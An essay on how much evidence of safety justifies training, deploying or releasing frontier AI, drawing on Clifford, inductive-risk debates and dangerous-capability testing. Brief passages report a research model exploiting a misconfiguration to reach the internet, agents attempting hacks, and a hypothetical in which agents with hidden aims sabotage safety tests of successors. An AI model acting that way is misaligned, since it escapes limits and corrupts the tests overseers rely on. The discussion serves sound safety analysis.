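# How much evidence of safety is needed before building or releasing powerful AI

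## Being confident enough to proceed

How much evidence of safety a person should have before taking a dangerous step is an old question in ethics and the theory of knowledge. Companies and governments now face it when they decide whether to build or release powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The usual starting point is a story from the English mathematician W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs. Others have hinted that it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive, so he tells himself that the ship has come home from many voyages, that Providence will look after the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. By sailing day he sincerely believes that the ship is safe. It sinks in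 mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

Clifford finds the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner's belief was sincere, but Clifford says he had "no right to believe on such evidence" because he had stifled his doubts when he could have looked into them. Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound and safely made this voyage and many more. He thinks the owner would be "not one jot" less guilty and would only have got away with it, because the wrong lay in how he came by his belief, which the outcome could not change. This sounds harsh, but it is easier to accept when you consider the odds. If the ship had a one in ten chance of sinking, an equally careless owner would have seen it arrive safely nine times out of ten.

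The London weekly The Spectator rejected this diagnosis in the same month, complaining that the story gets its force from the owner's financial interest. It imagined a friend of the owner who planned to sail on the ship himself, trusted the owner's word and dismissed the doubts. The friend's evidence would be just as thin, but the magazine's writer thought his belief would be at worst a generous mistake. The writer also cited Columbus, who sailed west on two false beliefs with hardly any evidence behind them, that Asia reached much further east than it does and that the globe was smaller than it is. The objection has some force, since most readers do react to the insurance money. But it overlooks that the owner gambles with other people's lives, while the friend gambles with his own. Columbus is an awkward example for the same reason, because he had a frightened crew with him, whom he calmed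 with a wrong guess about why the compass needle was wandering.

Clifford went on to argue that it is always wrong to believe anything, however trivial, on insufficient evidence. The American philosopher William James replied in 1896 that some choices cannot be postponed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), James let people go beyond their evidence when the evidence cannot settle the matter, the issue is momentous, and doing nothing is also a choice. This does little to excuse the shipowner, because an inspection could have settled much of the question, even though keeping the emigrants in port would also have had consequences for them.

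Someone can also reject Clifford's rule about belief and still want the ship inspected. Clifford considers the objection that only the owner's act was wrong, and that even a man who feels certain of his ship should have it examined before trusting other people's lives to it. He agrees that the man should do this, since even someone who cannot shake off a belief can choose how to act, but he thinks the belief deserves blame too. The point about action is useful on its own for decisions about dangerous technology, because an official or a chief executive can order tests whatever they privately believe.

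### Three questions for an honest owner

Suppose that the owner had wanted to do right. Clifford's talk of "insufficient evidence" would have left him with three separate things to settle.

The shipowner would have had to decide how probable a safe arrival must be, since no inspection could make it certain. With 300 people on board, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the ship and everyone on it comes to 0.3 expected deaths per voyage, and a one-in-ten chance comes to 30. Many people would accept the smaller risk for a good enough reason and refuse the larger. Clifford does not say how small the risk must be.

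He would also have had to decide how much to investigate before trusting any such number. Two owners might both put the chance of a safe arrival at 95 per cent, one because the ship has always come back before, the other because a surveyor has spent a week in dry dock inspecting the hull. On hearing of a single rotten plank, the first owner might drop to 50 per cent, while the second might barely change his estimate, because the surveyor has already looked for rotten planks and allowed for them. Philosophers call this a difference in the weight of evidence behind a probability. Clifford is angry with the shipowner mostly for choosing not to find out more when he could have.

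In the story, the owner alone decides whether the ship sails, and he would pay for the repairs and holds the insurance policy. The emigrants, who will drown if he is wrong, have no say. Clifford doubts that anyone who already holds a strong belief, or wants to hold it, can investigate it fairly. If Clifford is right, the owner's judgment is biased before the inspection begins. A port inspector, an insurer and a passenger might examine the same hull and set different standards for letting the ship sail. Settling one of these questions also doesn't settle the others. An inspector could survey the ship exhaustively, learn that it has a one-in-five chance of sinking, and still let it sail.

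### Credence, stakes and two ways to be wrong

A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. *Evidence* is whatever the person has learned that bears on whether the claim is true. The surveyor's report and the ship's record of past voyages are evidence about the ship, but the owner's dislike of repair bills is not.

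The *stakes* of acting on a claim are how much better or worse things go depending on whether the claim is true. Credence and stakes can vary separately. A cook who is 95 per cent sure that a sauce contains no peanuts might readily serve it to most guests. If a guest has a severe peanut allergy, the cook's evidence and credence are the same, but being wrong would do much more harm.

A safety judgment can be wrong in two ways. Judging a dangerous thing safe is a *missed danger*, or false negative, and judging a safe thing dangerous is a *false alarm*, or false positive. The shipowner's error is a missed danger. Clifford's other story in the same essay, which people retell much less often, concerns a false alarm. Agitators on an island publicly accuse members of a religious sect of stealing children, and a commission later finds the accused innocent, on evidence that the agitators could easily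 have collected. Clifford condemns the agitators exactly as he condemns the shipowner.

A smoke detector shows how the two errors trade against each other. If the manufacturer sets it to go off at less smoke, it catches more fires but also gives more false alarms, such as over burnt toast. Only a better sensor reduces both errors. Most households accept many false alarms to catch one fire early, because a missed fire may kill someone while a false alarm wastes only a minute. But if the alarm goes off every morning, someone takes out the battery, leaving the house with no working detector.

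Wrongly approving a new drug can kill people, and so can wrongly rejecting one. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in a thousand. The chance that a trial of 300 people includes no such reaction is 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 74 per cent. With 3,000 people, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The strength of "no deaths in the trial" as evidence of safety therefore depends on the size of the trial. Researchers may also reject a good drug because a few patients happened to fall ill for unrelated reasons. People whom the drug would have saved then die, and nobody can identify them. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts any hypothesis has to weigh errors like these against each other.

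False alarms about AI might also lead to deaths by delaying cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and says that not building it either deprives humanity of such benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so The Spectator's warning about interested belief applies to him. But his interest in AI doesn't rule out real harm from delay, and the same essay argues for slowing down.

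### Three decisions about an AI system

These systems are large AI models of the kind that power chatbots and coding assistants. To train one, developers first use computers to adjust the model's *weights*, an enormous set of numbers, until it predicts a huge body of text well (pre-training). They then adjust the weights further by reinforcing successful attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning). Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, so developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it afterwards. People in the industry call the most capable current models "frontier" models.

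The earliest decision is whether to start or continue a training run. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counts approving a costly pre-training run among the decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and a model that can operate software during training can do harm before anyone uses it. In September 2026 a research model inside the developer OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet, as NDTV reported in *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Later that month the company said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning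 run, which implies that a run needs fresh approval as it goes along.

The next decision is whether to use the model inside the company. Stix and Pistillo (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a model in internal use may have privileged access to the company's systems, and it lacks the outside scrutiny that follows a public release.

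The last step is release, which lets outsiders use the model. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law enacted in September 2025, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Lending a model to an outside tester does not count as deployment. The law also requires large developers to review their safeguards before they use a model extensively in-house, because a model that only employees use can create risks too (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

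A company can decide to go ahead with one of these steps but not another. Anthropic treated them separately on 30 November 2026, when it delayed the early training of its next model until January, set a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help research future ones, and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

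For now, chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and other senior people at the companies make these decisions. Pistillo and colleagues fear that companies will soon hand some of the decisions to AI agents. Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block training, internal use or release, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### What counts as a catastrophe

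Not every AI failure is a catastrophe. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, a court or a refund may put right much of the harm to its user. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

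Two broad dangers underlie that list. The first is mass-casualty misuse, in which people use a model to kill, for instance by getting its help with a pathogen they could not have made alone. The second is loss of control, which requires no malicious user. Pistillo and colleagues use the term for cases where people can no longer control an AI system or its effects on the world, whether temporarily or permanently. Either danger could cause far more than the 50 casualties at which the Californian definition begins, and in the most extreme cases could harm most or all of humanity.

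The chance of such an event also depends partly on what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since safeguards, careful training and a willingness to hold a model back all change the odds. Similarly, the shipowner could have refitted the ship. So a credence that "the system is safe" has to be about a particular system, with particular safeguards, in a particular use.

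Some mistakes with AI can be undone, but others can't. A company that offers a model through its own website can withdraw it, and staff can shut down an internal deployment that goes wrong if they notice in time. But once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, no one can recall the copies, and no one can recall a pathogen that is already spreading.

Loss of control adds another difficulty, because the mistake might disable the means of discovering it. Pistillo and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company uses agents with hidden bad aims to help train and test the next model. The agents pass on those aims and sabotage the tests, so the company sees good results and deploys the successor, which is more capable and does the same again. No one has observed a full cycle of this, and people could still contain the 2026 incidents that Pistillo and colleagues cite,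 in which agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

Clifford allowed that people must often act on probabilities before they have enough evidence for belief, because acting and watching the results gives them the evidence they lacked. Shipbuilders learned a great deal from wrecks in this way. But this works only if people survive the failure and can still change course, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no such people. Holding a model back is usually easier to reverse than going ahead, though Amodei would reply that a lead lost to an authoritarian rival may never be regained.

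## Inductive risk and the judgment that a system is safe

However carefully developers test a model, they may miss that it is dangerous, so at some point someone has to decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough. Philosophers call the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*, a term Carl Hempel first used in 1965. They had already been debating since the late 1940s whether this risk forces scientists to make moral judgments. Richard Rudner made the bluntest case that it does in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). "Qua" is Latin for "as", and Rudner meant that scientists make moral judgments as part of doing science, not just as parents or voters.

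Rudner thought the usual arguments for this conclusion were weak. People had pointed out that a society has to value science to have any, that scientists choose which problems to study, and that scientists have preferences like everyone else. A critic could answer that the choices come before the scientific work, and that a good scientist keeps personal preferences out of the results. Rudner therefore looked for a value judgment inside the method, at a step that no scientist can skip.

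### Deciding that the evidence is strong enough

Rudner starts from the premise that scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses. He adds that no one ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, or the probability high enough. He claims that how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. If he is right, nobody can accept a hypothesis without making a value judgment.

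His two examples come from factory quality control. One hypothesis is that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of some toxic ingredient, and the other is that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles, judged from a sample, is not defective. We would demand much more confidence about the drug. Suppose that in each case the sample leaves a 1 per cent chance that the batch is bad. Shipping the buckles would risk some refunds, but shipping 10,000 doses of the drug, each lethal if the batch is bad, would mean an expected 100 deaths.

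Rudner thought statisticians already made this choice openly when they picked a significance level, which limits how often a test will report an effect where none exists. He quotes a textbook's remark that researchers commonly use levels of 5, 1 and 0.3 per cent and that there is "nothing sacred" about any of them. He describes the 5 per cent level as a willingness to be wrong one time in twenty, which is a little loose because the level limits only false positives. A test at that level can miss real effects far more often.

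Rudner also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, needed to be that the first detonation would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He did not know what probability they had required, why they had not required a higher one, or whether anyone had put the question in that form at all. He thought the last would be the most interesting to learn.

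### Reporting a probability instead

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey accepted most of this reasoning but used it to reject Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that if doing so would require value judgments, scientists should instead say how probable each hypothesis is on the evidence and leave the rest to whoever has to act.

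Jeffrey gives the example of a person deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that the ice will hold, and a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good. If skating is worth 1, a soaking −1 and staying ashore 0, the expected value of trying is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she should skate. If a soaking were ten times as bad, the expected value would be 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and she should stay ashore. Her credence is the same in both cases. She never has to accept that the ice will hold, because the calculation already allows for the chance that it won't.

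Jeffrey then considers a batch of polio vaccine. Inspectors have tested a sample and found no live virus, so the whole batch is probably clean. Jeffrey argues that whether this is probable enough to accept that the batch is clean depends on how the vaccine will be used, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. A physician may want to give it to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The probability could easily be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve either the physician or the vet badly. Adopting the strictest standard that anyone might need would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should either give the physician and the vet the same probability or make a separate decision for each use.

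An AI evaluator could work in the same way, telling a developer that there is a 3 per cent chance that a model could do something dangerous and leaving the developer to decide whether that is tolerable. A hospital that wants to run the model on a closed network could use the same figure and reach a different decision. Reporting a probability also keeps information that is lost when a claim is simply accepted. Robert Audi's *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (1982) illustrates this with a fair lottery of 1,000 tickets. Someone who accepts every claim that is at least 99.9 per cent probable will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, but will also believe that one ticket will win. A regulator who accepted 1,000 independent safety claims, each 99.9 per cent probable, would have a similar problem, because the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent.

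Rudner had anticipated this objection. He wrote that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of, say, 0.9 is simply accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He acknowledged that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, that it would be hard to put into practice, and that it is very unlike ordinary science, in which textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability. He allowed that such difficulties might defeat his view, but he did not think they could vindicate Rudner's.

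I think the skater is the better guide here to how people think, because she can be 80 per cent confident without accepting any further claim about her confidence.

Rudner's reply is stronger once the number is published. An evaluator who reports 3 per cent has chosen an estimation method and when to stop gathering evidence, and an equally competent colleague might have reported 1 or 10. Whether the estimate is good enough to report depends on how people will use it.

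### Believing a claim and acting on it

Rudner thought that scientists accept hypotheses and so cannot be morally neutral, whereas Jeffrey preserved their neutrality by denying that they accept hypotheses. Isaac Levi disagreed with both in a 1960 essay, later reprinted as *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), arguing that scientists can, do and ought to accept hypotheses without consulting their own values.

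According to Audi, Levi's main point is that accepting a hypothesis does not commit anyone to acting on it for a particular purpose. An astronomer can accept a claim about the age of a distant star without any practical aim. Levi agreed that scientists need some minimum probability for acceptance, but denied that their moral preferences have to set it. The rules of scientific inference might determine it instead, in which case a scientist committed to those rules would not need to make any further value judgment. He left open whether the rules would give every investigator the same minimum. If they don't, something other than the rules must explain why two scientists who follow them faithfully set different minimums.

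Levi later developed a theory of how an inquirer decides what to believe, which the philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*. An inquirer wants beliefs that are both true and informative, and must trade one aim against the other. Levi expressed this trade-off as an index of boldness between 0 and 1. The inquirer divides the index by the number of possible answers, rejects every answer whose probability falls below the result, and believes that one of the remaining answers is true.

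Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is worse than a human expert at some task, a 25 per cent chance that it is equally good and a 70 per cent chance that it is better. At a boldness of 1, the cut-off is one third, so she rejects the first two possibilities and believes that the model is better than the expert. At 0.3, the cut-off is 10 per cent, so she concludes only that the model is at least as good as the expert. At 0, she rejects nothing and suspends judgment. Her choice of boldness is a value judgment, but for Levi the values are scientific ones, about how much error to risk in order to learn more.

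This account fits the astronomer well, but it is much less help to someone deciding whether to release a model, because an index of boldness does not take into account the number of people who might die. Audi, who largely sides with Levi, uses Rudner's drug example to show the difference. He thinks a scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic but still refuse to support its general use, believing that the evidence is only just good enough for acceptance. The same scientist might take the drug himself if his life depended on it. Audi separates whether a claim is scientifically acceptable from whether it is reasonable to act on it, and he thinks morality bears on the second.

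If Levi and Audi are right, Rudner went too far in claiming that all scientific acceptance involves ethics. But a developer who judges a model "safe to release" is deciding what to do with it, and that decision still involves a value judgment. Rudner was writing only about acceptance, which he treated as a decision. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath note in *Pragmatic Encroachment* that later philosophers have gone further and made similar claims about knowledge.

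### Hedged reports

Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) offers scientists another way to stay neutral. He argues that they can avoid the supposedly value-laden decisions by making their uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully. He takes as his example the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz does not insist on probabilities. An evaluator who can't defend a probability of "3 per cent" might instead report that "five testers spent 200 hours on the model and did not get it to complete the task", which is almost certainly true whatever the model can do.

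Rudner's argument barely applies to a claim like this, because accepting it carries hardly any inductive risk. But the chief executive asked whether she could release the model, and somebody has to infer the answer from what five testers did in 200 hours. She may lack the expertise to make that inference herself, and if the evaluator makes it for her, the evaluator has only postponed the value judgment by hedging.

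Katie Steele had already made a similar point in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012). She accepts that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but thinks it can be repaired for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by considering the form in which they have to communicate their results. The IPCC, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent. An adviser whose estimate ranges from 60 to 75 per cent has to choose whether to use the word, and it is hard to see how she could choose well without considering which mistake would be worse. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, contains a similar objection, that the IPCC's authors cannot avoid "translating" claims either.

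Philosophers still disagree about this. Matthew Brown, in *For Values in Science*, describes a near consensus among specialists on science and values that value-free science is an untenable ideal. He shares that view, and people who take up the subject may be those who already found the arguments persuasive. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* defends Jeffrey and Levi, arguing that nobody has yet refuted their objections.

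### Choices made during the research

Jeffrey and Betz assume that scientists can finish their research and report what they found without making any moral choices. Heather Douglas challenges that assumption in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argues that scientists run inductive risks when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, as well as when they accept a hypothesis. People who read only the conclusion never learn of those risks, so they cannot weigh them.

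Her example is research into whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer. Regulators relied heavily on a study that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave groups of about 50 female rats daily doses of 1, 10 or 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight for two years, and compared their livers with those of undosed rats.

Some undosed rats get cancer too, so researchers need a standard for how large a difference to count as an effect. A strict standard reduces false alarms, which lead to needless costs for industry, but it misses more real dangers, which lead to illness. Toxicologists usually space doses a factor of ten apart, so one missed effect can put the supposedly safe dose at least ten times too high. Using more rats would reduce both errors, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of just 200.

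Classifying the data was just as difficult. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and got a different tumour count each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on some slides, so they voted and called four votes out of seven a consensus. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who calls every borderline growth cancerous. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

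If the pathologists did not know which slides came from dosed rats, their leanings would affect both groups alike and mostly cancel out. Douglas approves of such blinding, but it could not fully work here because the two higher doses visibly damaged the liver. An experienced pathologist could recognise those slides, which also had the most borderline growths.

The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the undosed rats, and some scientists concluded that dioxin is harmless below a certain threshold. They pointed out that eight of the nine cancerous livers at the middle dose, and all of those at the highest, also showed acute poisoning, which might itself have caused the cancers. Others replied that examining 50 rats could not reveal one extra cancer per hundred rats, a rate that would matter greatly across millions of people. Countries that assumed a threshold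 allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

Douglas thinks values can only affect how much risk of each error scientists accept, and cannot count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. Values make no practical difference when the chance of error is negligible or when a mistake would harm nobody outside the field. Her examples still weaken Jeffrey's proposal, because a probability of cancer calculated from those slides would depend on the pathologists' decisions about borderline growths. The physician and the vet would both be relying on those decisions.

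### Testing a model for a dangerous ability

The same choices arise in testing an AI model. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into a typical company's network without human help. If it can, the developer will delay release until it has better safeguards. Failing to detect this ability would make it available to criminals, while a false alarm would delay a useful product, perhaps one with tools that companies could use to find their own security flaws.

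The testers must first decide how hard to try to draw the ability out, which is called elicitation. Suppose the model succeeds at a certain break-in on 5 per cent of attempts. Testers who try once will probably see a failure and may conclude that the model can't do it. With ten attempts they have a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one success, and with a hundred attempts a 99 per cent chance. They can also give the model better tools or train it further on similar tasks. This extra effort makes them less likely to miss a danger, but they can overdo it. If specialists spend months tuning the model and give it hints because they know the answers, it may succeed in a way that no criminal could reproduce, which would be a false alarm. The right amount of effort depends partly on a factual question, how skilled and persistent criminals are. Nobody knows the answer exactly, so the testers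 also have to decide whether they would rather risk missing a danger or raising a false alarm.

Next they have to choose the tasks. If they test each step of an attack separately, such as finding a flaw or stealing a password, false alarms are more likely, because a model might manage every step and still be unable to combine them. If they test only complete attacks on a few simulated networks, a dangerous model might fail because of some oddity in the simulation. Published puzzles are easy to use, but the model may have seen the answers in training, so a high score could exaggerate its ability. Leaving out tasks in which a person helps the model simplifies the test, but the testers then learn nothing about what criminals could do by working with it.

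Testers must then choose a pass mark. In a hypothetical test of 20 tasks, a dangerous model has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task and a harmless one has a 30 per cent chance. Real testers would not know these figures, but knowing them makes the trade-off easy to calculate.

| Tasks solved before testers call the model dangerous | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm about a harmless model |
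|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 2% | 23% |
| 10 or more | 13% | 5% |
| 12 or more | 40% | 0.5% |

The testers can't choose a row from statistics alone. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and they want to minimise the expected harm. They should then choose the mark of 8 if a missed danger is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, 12 if it is less than about 1.4 times as bad, and 10 if it is in between. With 60 tasks of the same kind, both error rates could fall to around 1 per cent and the choice would matter much less, but good tasks are expensive.

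Some runs will be ambiguous. The simulated network may crash just as the model is about to get in, or the model may succeed through a mistake in the test's set-up that a real network would not have. Suppose the model clearly solves 8 of 20 tasks, clearly fails 9, and leaves 3 in doubt. With a pass mark of 10, testers who count the doubtful runs as failures score the model at 8 and call it harmless, while testers who count them as successes score it at 11 and call it dangerous. If they throw out the doubtful runs, the model has solved 8 of 17, or 47 per cent, which is just below the equivalent pass mark of 50 per cent.

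Blinding helps less in tests of AI models than in rat studies. Testers can hide from the graders which company made the model, but a bias towards "failure" cancels out only if it applies equally to a comparison group. When the question is whether one model passes a fixed mark, the bias directly affects the result. Testers could grade an older model alongside the new one, which would show whether the new model is better, but not whether it is dangerous.

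They also have to interpret a score of zero. A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of failing 50 times in a row. Treating those 50 failures as proof that the ability is absent is like inferring a safe threshold from a study of 50 rats. That might be harmless for a nuisance such as spam, but a group that can make 10,000 attempts to attack a power company would expect about 100 successes.

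A team in a hurry could try each task once, leave out the tasks with human help, set the mark at 12 and count doubtful runs as failures, and defend each choice as normal practice. Together, these choices would make the team far more likely to miss a danger than any one of them would alone. If the team then reported a probability, as Jeffrey recommends, the number would look neutral but still depend on all four choices.

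### Which values, and how strict

Rudner and Douglas give reasons for thinking that values enter the judgment that a system is safe, but someone can accept those reasons and still set a lax standard. A person who cares a great deal about delayed cures can use them to demand more evidence of danger before holding a model back. Emergency rooms and courts both take the consequences of error seriously, but they guard against opposite errors. Douglas observed in 2007 that emergency rooms accept many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

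Jonah Messinger, Florian Metzler and Huw Price quote that passage in *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of cold fusion, and use it to argue for a lower bar. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, and within months most scientists dismissed them. Messinger and his co-authors, some of whom work in the field, argue that the critics ignored the harm of wrongly rejecting a possible source of cheap, clean energy. This is a fair use of the argument, but keeping a doubtful research topic open uses some grant money and causes some embarrassment, while releasing a possibly dangerous model could do much more harm.

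Even people who agree about how bad each error is can disagree about how cautious to be. Suppose two testers both think a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the model has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. One minimises expected harm and chooses the mark of 12 from the table, because the danger is so improbable. The other chooses 8, because he follows the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose whatever does least badly on the worst assumption about the facts, however improbable that assumption is. Jeffrey thought that anyone who followed Wald's rule everywhere would be treating nature as a malevolent opponent, but he admitted that maximum caution is sometimes right and that nobody had explained when. How improbable a catastrophe must be before going ahead, and whose values should count, are separate questions.

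Rudner made the modest recommendation that scientists be precise about the value judgments they are making and might have made. An AI developer could follow it by writing down, before testing begins, the number of attempts, the tasks, the pass mark and how it will treat doubtful runs, with its reasons for each choice. An outsider who worried more about missed dangers could then count the doubtful runs differently and see whether the verdict changed. Rudner thought we would need a science of ethics to learn which value judgments scientists ought to make, and he doubted that one would be properly under way for many generations.

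## Pragmatic encroachment and knowing that a system is safe

After testing a model, a company is more likely to say that it knows the model is safe than that it has accepted a hypothesis. Rudner argued that the harm an error would do affects how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a claim. Some later philosophers think it affects knowledge too. On their view, two people could have the same evidence for the same true claim, but only one would know it, because the other would suffer more, or do more damage, by being wrong. Philosophers call this *pragmatic encroachment*, since practical matters encroach on a question that most people take to be only about truth. Their opponents, called *purists*, think that only things that bear on truth, such as evidence and the reliability of a person's methods, can separate knowing something from guessing right.

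### The bank on Saturday

Keith DeRose published the best-known example in 1992, and Jason Stanley reworked it in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). In Stanley's version, Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday afternoon and plan to stop at the bank to deposit their wages. The queues are long. They have no bills due, so a day's delay would not matter. Hannah says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow, because she was there on a Saturday morning two weeks ago.

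In the second story the couple have a bill coming due and very little in their account, so they need to deposit the money by Saturday. Hannah remembers the same visit. Sarah points out that banks do change their hours, and Hannah says that she doesn't know the bank will be open. Stanley asks readers to assume that it will be open. He thinks Hannah is right both times, and that she lacks knowledge in the second story only because a mistake would have worse consequences for her.

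But the stories differ in other ways. Sarah mentions the possibility of a mistake only in the second. Hannah also sounds less sure there, and if she no longer believes that the bank will be open, that alone would explain why she doesn't know it. DeRose's original story rules out this explanation. In the passage that *Against Contextualism* (2013) quotes, he is still as confident as before when he tells his wife that he doesn't know and had better go in and make sure. When experimenters removed these differences and gave the stories to students, most said that Hannah knew in both cases, although they agreed less strongly when the bill was due.

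*Interest-Relative Invariantism* gives a simpler pair of cases. Ankita and Bojan are students who are equally good at finding typos in their own work. Ankita already has a place on a good graduate programme and doesn't care about her grade. Bojan's instructor gives a C to any paper with a typo, and a C would lose him a lucrative scholarship. Each has proofread their paper once, and neither paper has any typos. Most people will agree that Ankita can hand hers in and that Bojan should read his again, but it takes a further argument to show that Bojan doesn't know his paper has no typos.

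### From acting to knowing

Applied to Hannah, the argument runs:

1. If Hannah knows that the bank will be open on Saturday, she may rely on its being open when she decides what to do.
2. When the bill is due, she may not rely on its being open. She should queue now, or check.
3. So when the bill is due, she does not know that the bank will be open.

If she does know it when no bill is due, on the same evidence, then whether she knows depends on the stakes.

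Fantl and McGrath (2019) point out in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment* that this last step needs *fallibilism*, the view that someone can know a thing without being certain of it. An infallibilist, who thinks that knowledge requires a probability of 1, can accept both premises and say that Hannah never knew, since one visit two weeks ago could not make her certain. But infallibilism implies that hardly anyone knows when their train leaves or where they parked the car. Fantl and McGrath accept the claim about stakes reluctantly, and write that they would gladly give it up if they could find an adequate defence of infallibilism.

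The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which Fantl and McGrath have done the most to defend. *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know* (Fantl and McGrath 2014) traces it to Clifford, who thought that nobody could condemn the shipowner's action for lack of evidence without also condemning the belief behind it. Fantl and McGrath imagine a visitor to a nautical museum who reads on a placard that an old three-masted ship is still seaworthy, and walks on. If people can learn anything from placards, she now knows that the ship is seaworthy. But an owner whose only evidence was the same placard would not be justified in sending hundreds of emigrants to sea. By premise 1, he does not know that the ship is seaworthy, even if it is.

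Fantl and McGrath then argue for the premise in four steps. Suppose the owner knows that his ship is seaworthy. He can then use this fact as a reason to believe other things, for instance that the ship would come home from a modest voyage on normal seas. If so, he can also use it to conclude that an inspection would waste money, since a seaworthy ship would simply pass. And if it gives him a reason to believe that, it gives him a reason to skip the inspection. They imagine the owner's son accepting every step but the last, and then asking what reason his father could have for not bothering with an inspection. The question sounds absurd because his father has just explained that the inspection would waste money.

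The fourth step goes from having a reason to having a good enough one. Fantl and McGrath claim that once the owner's evidence is good enough for the ship's soundness to count as a reason at all, any remaining weakness in that evidence can't make it wrong to sail, though something else might. A thief may know that a bank has poor security, but he still shouldn't rob it. Similarly, a developer that has promised a customer exclusive use of a model might have no right to release it, even if the developer knows the model is harmless.

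Stanley holds a stronger principle, which he defended with John Hawthorne in 2008. They think that when a choice depends on whether something is true, it is appropriate to treat it as a reason for acting if, and only if, you know it. Fantl and McGrath claim that knowledge is enough for acting, but not that it is necessary. In his reply to Fantl and McGrath, the purist Baron Reed describes a case where this difference matters. A professor recommends a student because he has every reason to believe that she will graduate with honours, and then she doesn't. He acted reasonably, though he can't have known that she would, since it was false. This doesn't conflict with Fantl and McGrath's principle, but Hawthorne and Stanley would have to say that he should have relied on something he did know, perhaps that she would probably get honours.

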